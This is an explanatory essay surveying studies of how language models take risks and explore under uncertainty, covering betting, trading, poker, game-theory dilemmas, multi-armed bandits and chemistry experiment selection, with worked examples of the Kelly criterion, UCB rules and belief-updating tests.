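The models in these experiments are old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026. Lee and colleagues used low-cost or small open models from 2024 and 2025, and the Iowa study used models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. There appears to be no published replication of the slot-machine experiment on a leading 2026 model, and studies of other gambling tasks suggest that its results may not carry over to such models.

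*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 1 on a task similar to the stopping game, in which the player inflates a balloon for rewards and loses them all if it pops. The models tended either to take no risks or to risk everything. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 on 90 choices between a gamble and a sure amount. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the models gambled more and chose more consistently. More gambling can be an improvement in this task, since a player who always took the option with the higher average payoff would gamble 55% of the time.

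More recent models mostly make that calculation correctly. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered models single choices between a sure amount and an even chance of two outcomes. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 each accepted at least 94% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of those that were worth less. GPT-4o-mini, which was also tested in the slot-machine study, accepted 53.6% of the gambles that were worth less and 56.6% of those that were worth the same. Both rates are close to chance, so its unfavorable bets may reflect noise more than boldness. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a clearer failure of competence, in which some models that don't reason in writing became more willing to accept a gamble as the possible loss grew.

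A single choice with stated odds is much easier than a long game with unknown ones. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, bet on a full season of English football. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets. It sets the share of the balance to bet at

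(rp − (1 − p))/r,

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar on a winning bet. For the slot machine, p is 0.3 and r is 2, so the result is −0.05, and a negative share means no bet. In football the player has to estimate p. Suppose a winning bet earns a dollar per dollar staked and the true chance is 48%. The right bet is then nothing, but a model that puts the chance at 55% will stake 10% of its money and think itself prudent.

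Every model lost money on average over five attempts. GPT-5.4 did best with an average loss of 8%, and several models were ruined in some attempts. The rules required at least one bet on each of the 120 matchdays but allowed bets of a penny, so a model could have lost almost nothing. Grady and colleagues blame the losses on poor adaptation and too little allowance for errors in the models' own estimates, both of which are failures of competence. They also gave Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers on sports prediction and betting, and it still lost money on average.

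## Payoffs, prices and news as added information

Opus 4.6 received relevant research papers before betting on football, and it still lost money. Relevant information ought to change a model's decisions, but it may make them bolder or more careful without improving them.

### Payoffs in a dilemma

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested models on 1,535 dilemmas that GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. The story describes how good or bad each outcome would be but gives no numbers. In a second version, the researchers added the payoffs. With invented numbers, the minister's payoff first, they might look like this:

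| | Rival limits | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Minister limits | 6, 6 | −8, 9 |
| Minister accelerates | 9, −8 | −3, −3 |

The minister gets a higher payoff by accelerating, whatever the rival does (9 instead of 6, or −3 instead of −8), and so does the rival. If both accelerate, neither can gain by changing only its own choice, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. But the two payoffs then total −6, compared with 12 if both limit. Nash accuracy is the share of results that are equilibria, and utilitarian accuracy is the share with the highest total payoff. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, so no result can count towards both measures.

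The comparison covered 14 models and two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each model played against itself for a single round, so it had no past moves to respond to. Stating the payoffs raised Nash accuracy by 7.7 points and lowered utilitarian accuracy by 10.6. The effect varied widely between models. Utilitarian accuracy fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

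Whether self-interested play is risky depends on the game. In the table above, a minister who accelerates can't end up below −3, while one who limits may end up at −8, so the selfish choice is also the safer one. In Chicken, the selfish choice is to go straight, which risks a crash. The published averages combine the two games, so they don't show whether stating payoffs made the models more or less willing to accept a bad outcome.

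Prompt length can't explain the shift, because the shortest prompts produced the most self-interested play. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and gave only the payoffs of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium 91% of the time. With the story alone, they cooperated in 47% of these dilemmas, so they can't have chosen the equilibrium in more than 53%. When given both, they cooperated more than with the payoffs alone but less than with the story alone. The effect of stated payoffs, like that of stated odds in the slot machine, depends on what else is in the prompt.

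Information about the other player can also make results worse. In a further test with six models, the researchers added text saying that the players had exchanged messages or signed contracts. In Chicken, models told that the other driver would swerve often went straight. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Going straight is the best reply to a driver who will swerve, but the players crashed when both relied on the same kind of assurance.

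### News and trading

A trading agent decides which stocks to buy and how much of its money to risk. The share of its money in stocks is its exposure, and the largest fall in its account's value from a peak is its maximum drawdown. If the market drops by 20%, an agent with all its money in the market loses 20%, while one with 40% in the market and the rest in cash loses 8%. The second agent will look more skilful in a falling market and less skilful in a rising one, even if both know equally little about stocks.

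In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had models trade the stocks of 56 large American companies during the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. After every fifth trading day, the model received price indicators for each stock and up to three recent headlines about it, then placed orders that went through at the next morning's opening price.

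To measure the value of the news, Wang repeated the runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash in two altered forms. One had no news at all. In the other, each stock that had news received another stock's headlines, which kept the amount and kind of text roughly the same and changed only its relevance. Names and dates were absent from all these runs, so that the models couldn't easily recognise the companies. The table gives the average difference from the normal runs in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

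| Measure | No news | Another stock's news |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) |
| Share in stocks | +3.8 (−2.2 to +9.6) | −1.8 (−5.2 to +1.6) |
| Worst five-day loss | +0.8 (+0.2 to +1.5) | +0.6 (−0.4 to +1.4) |
| Maximum drawdown | +1.1 (−0.4 to +2.8) | +1.8 (−0.2 to +3.7) |

Neither change made the decisions measurably worse. In both altered forms, the average trade did slightly better against the market over the next five days, but the difference could be due to chance. Yet the models gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions in the normal runs, and in Wang's main study, all five models that traded actively were more likely to buy stocks with positive news. The headlines influenced what they bought, but prices already reflected most of the news by the time the orders went through.

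The average change in exposure was small, but Luna and Gemini had larger changes in opposite directions. Without headlines, Luna put 13.9 percentage points more of its money in stocks, and Gemini put in 6.4 points less. Headlines therefore made Luna more cautious and Gemini bolder.

Only one of seven risk measures, the worst five-day loss, changed clearly when the news was missing, so the evidence that news protects an agent is weak. The experiment also leaves open whether the content of the headlines mattered for risk. Wang concludes that it didn't, because the runs with swapped news showed no clear change. But the worst loss increased by an estimated 0.6 points in those runs, almost as much as the 0.8 points without news. If irrelevant headlines protected the agents as well as relevant ones, the increase with swapped news should be close to zero.

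Prices had a more visible effect on exposure to stocks. At the market's peak in February 2020, the agents in the main study held an average of 69% of their money in stocks. At the low in March they held 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the recovery, they held only 42%. They became cautious after most of the losses had happened and stayed cautious for much of the rebound.

Two other trading studies reported agents' returns with different kinds of information. In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) had models trade 20 large American stocks each day from March to June 2025. They first removed the news, then also the fundamentals (figures such as a company's market value and price-to-earnings ratio).

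| Model | Return with everything | Without news | Without news or fundamentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.2% | −1.2% | −3.4% |

Chen and colleagues take the falling returns as evidence that both sources matter, but the differences are small compared with how much returns varied from run to run. With 20 stocks, the standard deviation was 1.7 points for Kimi-K2 and 3.9 for GPT-OSS-120B, and each average comes from only three runs. The comparison also doesn't include exposure or drawdown. An agent with less information may have chosen worse stocks or held a different amount of stock, and the returns alone can't show which.

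*TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) compared information sources for GPT-4o-mini as it traded Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in early 2024. Decisions made at the analysis stage from market data alone returned 33.1%, with a maximum drawdown of 9.1%. Adding fundamentals, news and social-media sentiment at that stage lowered the return and increased the drawdown, a worse result than simple caution would produce.

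At a later stage of the same system, a trading agent using the combined sources returned 13.6% with a drawdown of 5.0%. The smaller drawdown can't be credited to the extra information, because the decision process had also changed. The sources also had an unfair advantage in some tests, because the sentiment data came from online searches that could reveal later events.

Exposure also accounts for much of the results in this study. When Li and colleagues allowed GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4 to invest only part of their money, returns fell from 29.6% to 12.5% and drawdowns from 12.1% to 5.0%. Both fell to a little over two fifths of their former level, which is about what we would expect if an agent made the same trades with two fifths of the money.

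### Higher stakes in poker

New information can also change the cost of taking part. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em. Six copies of one model played each game, with 1,000 chips each. In every hand, two players must make bets called the small and big blinds. The others can fold, match the big blind or raise the amount everyone must bet to continue.

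The researchers raised the big blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. Only a few numbers in the prompt had to change, so its length stayed almost the same. They measured how often a model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised before any shared cards appeared. These are the average changes for each step up in the blinds, in percentage points:

| Model | Entering | Raising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 |
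| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.26 | −0.12 |

Five of the six models became more careful on both measures. Claude's trend amounts to a drop of about 14 percentage points in hands entered between the lowest and highest blinds. GPT-5.4 began as the boldest model, entering about 45% of hands, and mostly cut back on raising. Gemini was already the most cautious and hardly changed. Rong and colleagues note that this steadiness could reflect either a sound policy or a failure to take the stakes into account.

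The other five models were not necessarily prudent, because folding loses more chips when the blinds are higher. With blinds of 5 and 10, a player who folds every hand loses an average of 2.5 chips a hand, because they post each blind once every six hands. With blinds of 100 and 200, they lose 50 chips a hand, or 5% of the starting stack. Higher blinds therefore change which hands are worth playing, and the study doesn't compare the models with a calculated best strategy. It shows that most of them respond to the stakes, but not whether they respond by the right amount or even in the right direction.

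In a second test, only one player at the table had fewer chips, either 500 or 100. Most models again entered fewer hands with a smaller stack, so being short of chips didn't make them gamble desperately. GPT-5.4 still entered often but raised less at 100 chips, and Gemini's play changed little.

### Feedback from a risk limiter

A trading agent can also get feedback on the risks it has just tried to take. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) put a risk limiter between the model and the market. This program reduces or blocks positions that break preset limits. The model made 52 weekly decisions about an American stock index, Bitcoin and Ethereum. Its prompt included reports of the limiter's recent interventions and a summary of up to 52 past steps, so the record of its risky proposals grew as it traded.

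Xue tracked how often the limiter intervened and how much it had to change. If a model proposes putting 60% of its money in Bitcoin and 40% in the index, and the limit is 35% for each, the limiter removes 25 and 5 points. The gap is 0.30, and the model's calibration score is

1 − 0.30/1.00 = 0.70.

The denominator is the model's total proposed exposure or 1, whichever is larger. Fewer interventions and a higher score mean that the model's proposals fit the limits better, but not necessarily that its judgement is better. A model that kept all its money in cash would never trigger this limit and would score a perfect 1.

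The number of interventions can also be a poor guide to risk. Xue ran a rule-based agent with limits of 20%, 35% and 50% per asset, and the limiter clipped an average of 128, 143 and 133 decisions respectively. Although these counts were similar, the agent's volatility, which measures how much its returns vary, was 0.065 under the 20% limit and about 0.10 under the other two.

Xue tested whether the models used the feedback by comparing true reports with false ones in the same format and with no reports. True feedback improved calibration for some models and returns for others. In some cases, models given false reports or none had higher short-term returns but a worse fit with the limits. Xue also found that false reports could make models too conservative by describing dangers that hadn't occurred.

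### A single line compared with more information

Wang also compared the effect of instructions with that of more news. GPT-5.6 Luna traded a shorter list of nine stocks and funds with one change to its prompt at a time. The table gives the average differences from the standard prompt in percentage points:

| Change | Share in stocks | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at least 30% cash when the market is uncertain or risky | −30.3 | −9.4 |
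| Always keep 50% cash | −49.6 | −18.4 |
| Six headlines per stock instead of three | −1.7 | −4.5 |
| No headlines, but a news score | −4.3 | +0.8 |

A single rule about cash changed exposure many times more than doubling the number of headlines did. The extra headlines may have reduced drawdown, although the interval for the reduction runs from 0.2 to 9.9 points. None of the changes had a measurable effect on returns overall. Always keeping half the money in cash improved returns by 24.3 points in 2022, when the market fell, and reduced them by 24.8 points in 2020, when it rebounded, as lower exposure should. Luna followed the rules reliably, but they didn't help it choose better stocks.

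A change that adds almost no text can change the agents' exposure to the market. When Wang gave the agents real company names and dates instead of aliases, their portfolios followed the market more closely in 38 of 43 pairs of runs. The agents held more of the market but didn't get better at picking stocks.

A game about competing AI companies gives another comparison. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had models choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development advances a company by 1 unit and unsafe development by 1.5, with a higher payment for the round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front wins a prize of 100, but it may lose both the prize and its earlier payments with probability

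maximum risk × share of its rounds played unsafely.

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. If it is 60%, a winner that played unsafely in half its rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. Companies that finish behind always keep their payments.

In races with three to five companies, the researchers added a description of the executive's attitude to risk, with six levels from cautious to bold. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in these percentages of its decisions:

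| Position in the race | No description | Two most cautious levels | Two boldest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front or tied | 19.7 | 5.9 | 63.2 |
| In the middle | 30.4 | 14.6 | 54.3 |
| Last | 33.1 | 12.1 | 50.2 |

For companies in front, the choice of description made a 57-point difference. With no description, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but with a description of a bold executive, it took more when it was ahead. A summary of its unsafe choices across all positions would not show this reversal.

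Pham and colleagues also tested a longer, more informative addition, a card with the immediate payment, progress and risk already calculated for each combination of actions. Unsafe play rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, but the intervals around the two figures overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference appeared later, once earlier choices had begun to affect the race.

The description therefore had a much larger effect than the arithmetic, although the two experiments used different set-ups. The description and the cash rules also had an advantage over the headlines and arithmetic because they indicated how the model should behave. GPT-5-nano may have been playing the executive role it was given, and Luna was following an order. The poker study is better evidence that content can matter without such guidance, since changing a few numbers made most models play fewer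 hands.

Errors in tracking the race may also cause some unsafe choices. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 16.7% of the time.

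## Past results in context and the choice to explore

A record of past results covers only the options a model has chosen, whereas the model sees payoffs, prices and headlines whatever it does. If the model never tries an option, even a long record will contain no evidence about that option. The model therefore has to decide how much reward to give up now to learn something useful for later.

### Bandits and regret

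Researchers study this decision with a game called the multi-armed bandit. The player has several options, called arms, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. In each round, the player picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Exploitation means picking the arm that looks best so far instead of exploring.

The usual measure of success is regret. Over T rounds it equals

T × (average reward of the best arm) − (the player's expected total reward).

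Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and every other arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. A player who never plays the best arm gets 0.2 less per round on average than one who always plays it, so its regret after 100 rounds is 20. A good player's regret also grows, but more and more slowly, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules achieve this by giving little-tried arms a bonus. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, use a version that picks the arm with the highest value of

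average reward so far + √(C/n),

where n is the number of times the player has tried the arm and C, which they set to 1, controls how much the rule explores. Suppose a player has tried arm A 50 times and arm B only twice:

| Arm | Tries | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| B | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |

The rule picks B despite its lower average because one success in two tries is very weak evidence. If every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, B still has a 36% chance of being the better arm. Thompson sampling, another standard method, picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, so it would pick B 36% of the time.

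If B's average stays at 0.5, a player following the UCB rule will try it 16 more times before returning to A, losing about 1.6 in total reward. If B's true average is 0.8, the player gains 0.2 in every later round. Exploring is therefore worthwhile only when enough rounds remain for the possible gain to outweigh the loss, so the player should pick A in the last round.

### One success with GPT-4

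Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a five-armed bandit with success rates of 0.6 for the best arm and 0.4 for the others. Most games lasted 100 rounds. The prompt showed the history either as a raw list of choices and rewards or as a summary with the number of tries and the average reward for each arm. The researchers also varied whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore and whether the model reasoned step by step.

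They counted how often a model never picked the best arm in the last 50 rounds, and how often it picked the arm with the highest average so far. These are some of the results for GPT-4, with two simple rules for comparison:

| Player | Best arm never picked in last 50 rounds | Picked highest average so far |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 50% | 52% |
| Raw history, reasoning | 50% | 78% |
| Summary | 60% | 99% |
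| Summary, hint, reasoning | 30% | 93% |
| Summary, hint, reasoning with a reminder | 0% | 69% |
| UCB rule | 2% | 76% |
| Always pick highest average | 48% | 100% |

GPT-4 often ignored the first instruction to reason, so the researchers repeated it at the end of the prompt. Only the set-up with this reminder counted as a success. With the summary alone, GPT-4 picked the arm with the highest average almost every time, so it exploited well but barely explored. In two other set-ups, where GPT-4 gave a probability for each arm, it had the opposite problem. It kept choosing all the arms about equally often and never settled on the better ones.

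Each GPT-4 set-up in the table had only ten runs, so the researchers repeated the successful one 40 times over 200 rounds and compared it with the same prompt containing a raw history instead of a summary. GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the raw history. That difference is about one run versus five, which is weak evidence that the summary matters.

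The raw history even led to a higher median reward. A player who commits early does very well if it happens to pick the best arm, and the median doesn't show how badly it does in the other runs. The harm is clearer over 500 rounds. With a raw history and no hint or reasoning, GPT-4 picked the best arm only a handful of times in more than 60% of runs, and its average reward was well below that of the UCB rule.

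### Raw records and summaries

A summary might help because it saves the model some arithmetic. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested this in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* by giving models a raw history and asking only for the arm with the highest average, so the models didn't need to explore. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to do worse as the history grew, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. Arithmetic may explain part of the older models' trouble with raw histories, but it shouldn't be a problem for newer models in such a simple game.

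Many real decisions can't be summarized as simply. The best film to recommend depends on the user, so one average per film leaves out differences between users. Harris and Slivkins tested GPT-4o on a numerical task where the best option also depended on the case, with five options and 1,000 past rounds. When they gave it only the past cases most similar to the present one, it chose correctly about half the time. When they first averaged groups of similar cases, it chose correctly about 60% of the time. Both methods worked better than giving it the full history, but fell well short of a simple linear regression.

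Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, compared raw and summarised histories in 16 bandit tasks. They also tried a third format, which gave the model each arm's average and its UCB bonus, so that it only had to add two numbers and pick the highest total. The table shows win rates, the percentage of comparisons with other models and methods in which a player earned significantly more:

| History | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
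|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw list | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Summary | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Averages and bonuses | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |

The UCB rule had a win rate of 90.6%. Summaries helped the two Gemini models and the smallest Gemma, but not Gemma 9B. Calculating the bonuses for the models helped no more than a summary alone, even though it left them almost no arithmetic to do. Flash also learned very little from its summaries. In one group of tasks, the best arm made up 9.3% of Flash's choices after 100 rounds and 10.7% after 1,000, while its share of the UCB rule's choices rose from 32.7% to 65.0%.

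Summaries aren't better for every model, either. When Nie and colleagues trained Flash on games played by the UCB rule, its win rate was 65.6% with raw histories and 28.3% with summaries. Raw histories contain more information, and a model can learn to use it.

A raw list also repeats the model's own choices, which can influence the model regardless of the rewards they earned. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even if it earned a low reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it strongly favoured the best action among those already tried. In ordinary games with ten possible actions, it tried only 65% of them in 50 rounds, and hardly any new ones after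 the tenth round.

The larger model could usually apply the method but often didn't act on the result. When Schmied and colleagues asked it to work out the UCB values itself, its reasoning identified the right arm 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and the best of the arms it had already tried 58%. Making the model try every arm at the start helped most, bringing it close to the UCB rule. Once it had some evidence about each arm, it used that evidence fairly well.

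A newer model, Qwen3-32B, also did better overall with summaries in *Semantic Bandits* (2026). In one game where the arms had misleading names, it had tried only one arm by the ninth turn when given the full history, and an average of 1.7 arms when given a summary. All these summaries contain exact counts and averages, unlike those that agents usually write for themselves during compaction.

### Choosing experiments in chemistry and biology

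Scientists face a similar choice when they can run only a few experiments. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets. The datasets covered proteins, short peptides, chemical reactions, solar-cell materials and metal catalysts, and each contained between 301 and 159,129 candidates.

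In one dataset, each candidate is a reaction recipe that specifies a base, a solvent, a temperature, a concentration and a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst). The dataset contains 1,728 recipes with known yields. The model proposed five recipes at a time for ten rounds, and after each round the researchers looked up the yields and added them to its prompt. This let the model test about 3% of the recipes.

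The researchers tested prompts with three levels of background information. The fullest prompt gave the real names and properties of the ingredients. The second kept the properties but replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third removed the chemistry and presented the options as unrelated things such as cars, animals and trees.

More background helped on average, by about one round of experiments, but not reliably (95% interval −0.2 to 2.6 rounds). With full background, the models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but not on average. Background was sometimes harmful. In the recipe dataset, GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand, an obscure one, 48.5% of the time when it had no chemical information, but only 5.6% of the time when it saw the real names. With the names, it chose a much better-known ligand 63.3% of the time.

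#### Measuring how beliefs move

A model might do badly because it gives too much weight to its prior beliefs or to each new result. To find out which, Akke and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning after each round and estimate the probability the models assigned to each ingredient being part of the best candidate. They made a second estimate from how often each ingredient appeared in the proposed experiments. The two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

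A rational player doesn't expect its belief to rise or fall on average, because if it expected to become more confident, it would already be more confident now. If b is the belief in one round and b′ the belief in the next, the expected value of b′ is b. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

One test fits the line

b′ − b = β₀ + β₁b.

For a rational player, the slope β₁ is zero. A negative slope indicates overreaction, in which strong beliefs tend to weaken afterwards, as when a player becomes too sure after one good result and then has to back down. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, in which strong beliefs tend to grow stronger.

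The other test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of their squares. For a rational player, total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty on average. Suppose a player gives two solvents equal chances, then puts 90% on the first, then returns to equal chances. Its movement is

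(0.4² + 0.4²) + (0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.64,

yet it is exactly as uncertain as when it began. A rational player may occasionally swing like this, but over many games its excess movement averages zero. A positive average indicates overreaction.

Random errors in measuring the beliefs also look like overreaction, because an estimate that is too high in one round will usually fall in the next. Akke and colleagues corrected both tests for these errors and confirmed that the corrected results were close to zero for a simulated rational player.

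After the correction, all five models still overreacted at every level of background. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. This result covers only six datasets because the researchers couldn't measure beliefs well enough in the seventh. The correction can't remove a consistent bias, and GPT-5-mini's estimates were overconfident compared with the true results. The researchers couldn't tell whether the exaggeration came from the models or from GPT-5-mini. Estimates based on actions show the same pattern, so GPT-5-mini is less likely to be the whole explanation.

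#### Context-stickiness

Akke and colleagues use the term "context-stickiness" for the tendency to choose candidates close to those already in the context. They measured closeness by counting how many ingredients differ between a proposed candidate and the nearest one already tested. Reasoning made the models stay closer to tested candidates. The only method that stayed closer than the reasoning models was directed evolution, which changes one ingredient of the best candidate found so far.

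The researchers also fitted a formula to the choices, in which the probability of picking a candidate is proportional to

e^(Vμ + Uσ).

Here μ is a statistical model's predicted result for the candidate, and σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, both in standardised units. V shows how strongly a player seeks high predicted results, and U shows how strongly it seeks uncertainty. With full background, U was about −3 for the reasoning models, so if two candidates had the same predicted result but one was a unit more uncertain, the models were about a twentieth as likely to pick the more uncertain one as the other (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

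Yet the models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. When a model proposed an idea to explore, its next experiments included at least one ingredient from that idea 94% of the time. The models tried unfamiliar ingredients, but usually in combinations close to those already tested. How strongly a model expressed an intention to explore had no measurable relation to how novel or rare its chosen combinations were.

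To test whether the history of past results caused this, the researchers gave the models a tool that recommended candidates using a statistical model trained on all the results. With the tool and the history in the prompt, the models' choices moved about halfway towards those of statistical methods that seek out uncertainty. When the researchers removed the history, the choices became about as uncertainty-seeking as those of Thompson sampling. They removed one of the tool's filters at the same time, but a separate test with two models showed that removing the history accounted for most of the change.

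This is good evidence that a raw history keeps a model close to what it has already tried. It doesn't show that the models would explore well on their own. Without the history, they could learn about past results only through the tool, so some of the additional exploration presumably came from the tool. Akke and colleagues reply that the models' stated intentions also matched their choices better without the history, which a change in the tool's recommendations alone wouldn't explain.

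Removing the history improved performance on some datasets and hurt it on others, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Staying close to good candidates makes sense when the best ones resemble each other but works poorly when they are scattered. Seven datasets were too few to establish where each approach works better.

#### Competence or preference

Akke and colleagues attribute the lack of exploration to a competence gap. In their view, the models try to explore but can't identify the most informative candidates. If the models simply favored familiar options, an instruction to explore should have changed their choices. But when the researchers added a sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and to reduce uncertainty for later rounds, no measure of exploration changed significantly. A tool that supplied uncertainty estimates did help.

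The argument is plausible, but the researchers tried only one such instruction, and a model may write about exploring because that is how people discuss experiments. The failure also differs from the one Schmied and colleagues found, in which the model identified the right arm and then chose another. Here the models acted on their ideas, but those ideas were rarely far from the existing data. Training with rewards might fix the problem Schmied and colleagues found without fixing this one.

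### Cautious or overconfident?

The same choice can look cautious because it stays near known options and overconfident because it settles on one after a few tries. Suppose a player with many rounds left picks A over B in the earlier example. The player may understand how little it knows about B and dislike the uncertainty, and so act as if it subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. Or it may trust B's two results as much as A's 50, and so ignore the bonus and compare the averages.

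A second case separates them. If both of B's tries had succeeded, its average would be 1.0:

| Player | A | B after one success in two | B after two successes in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring (adds the bonus) | 0.74 | 1.21 | 1.71 |
| Overconfident (ignores it) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cautious (subtracts it) | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.29 |

The cautious player picks A in both cases, while the overconfident one switches to B after two successes. Asking the players how likely B is to be better would also help tell them apart. In the first case, a cautious player could correctly say 36% and still avoid B, whereas an overconfident player would give a much lower figure.

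In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) favour overconfidence as the explanation. They had Mixtral-8x7B choose between two buttons whose rewards averaged 99 and 101, with a standard deviation of 10. After five tries of each, the difference between the observed averages has a standard error of 6.3, about three times the true difference. But the model tended to settle on one button after a few rounds, often the worse one. It also settled on one when the two buttons were equally good. It lost no reward by doing so, but a few rounds of results could not have shown that the buttons were equal.

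Raising the randomness of the model's output hardly changed how firmly it settled on a choice, so random variation in its wording doesn't explain the result. But the model expressed more doubt and explored more after a pattern was added to its internal activity. Rahn and colleagues had derived this pattern from moments when the model's choices were less certain.

Models also settle early when the options are other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models delegated 50 tasks in a row, choosing between two agents each time. They usually committed to one agent within the first few rounds and kept it to the end, and in many runs it was the worse one.

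Over a whole game, committing early can be riskier than exploring. In the five-armed bandit, a player who sticks with the best arm earns a total reward of about 60 over 100 rounds, while one who sticks with any other arm earns about 40. A player who explores first gives up some reward early but is less likely to end up with only 40.

In the biochemical study, the two descriptions may fit successive steps of one process. A good early result makes the model too confident in that candidate's ingredients. This is an error of belief, unlike the loss chasing seen in betting games. The model then proposes similar candidates, so its next results come from the same small region. The longer record contains more evidence about that region but still almost none about the rest.

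## Memory length and cooperation in repeated games

When a model plays with a partner, its record of past rounds also shows how the partner responded. But the record covers only what the players have tried. If both players defect in every round, neither finds out how the other would respond to cooperation.

### Why cooperation can pay

Researchers usually study this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, see the result, and play again. These are common payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

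| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. When the game repeats, the partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose another round follows with probability 0.99, so the game lasts 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 3 × 100 = 300 points each. A player who always defects against a partner that cooperates until the first defection, and defects from then on, can expect 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 99, or 104 in total. With these payoffs, cooperating with such a partner is better whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

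Against a partner who defects every time, a player earns 0 points a round by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If both players are defecting, one of them can test the partner by cooperating for a single round, which loses only 1 point. If the partner responds and both cooperate from then on, that player gains 2 points in each of the 99 rounds expected to follow, or 198 in total. The test is worth making if it has more than about a 0.5% chance of success.

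Some models don't make such offers. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then cooperated. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 100-round games in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, models from the same period, rarely retaliated against partners who defected only occasionally.

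### Cooperation at different history lengths

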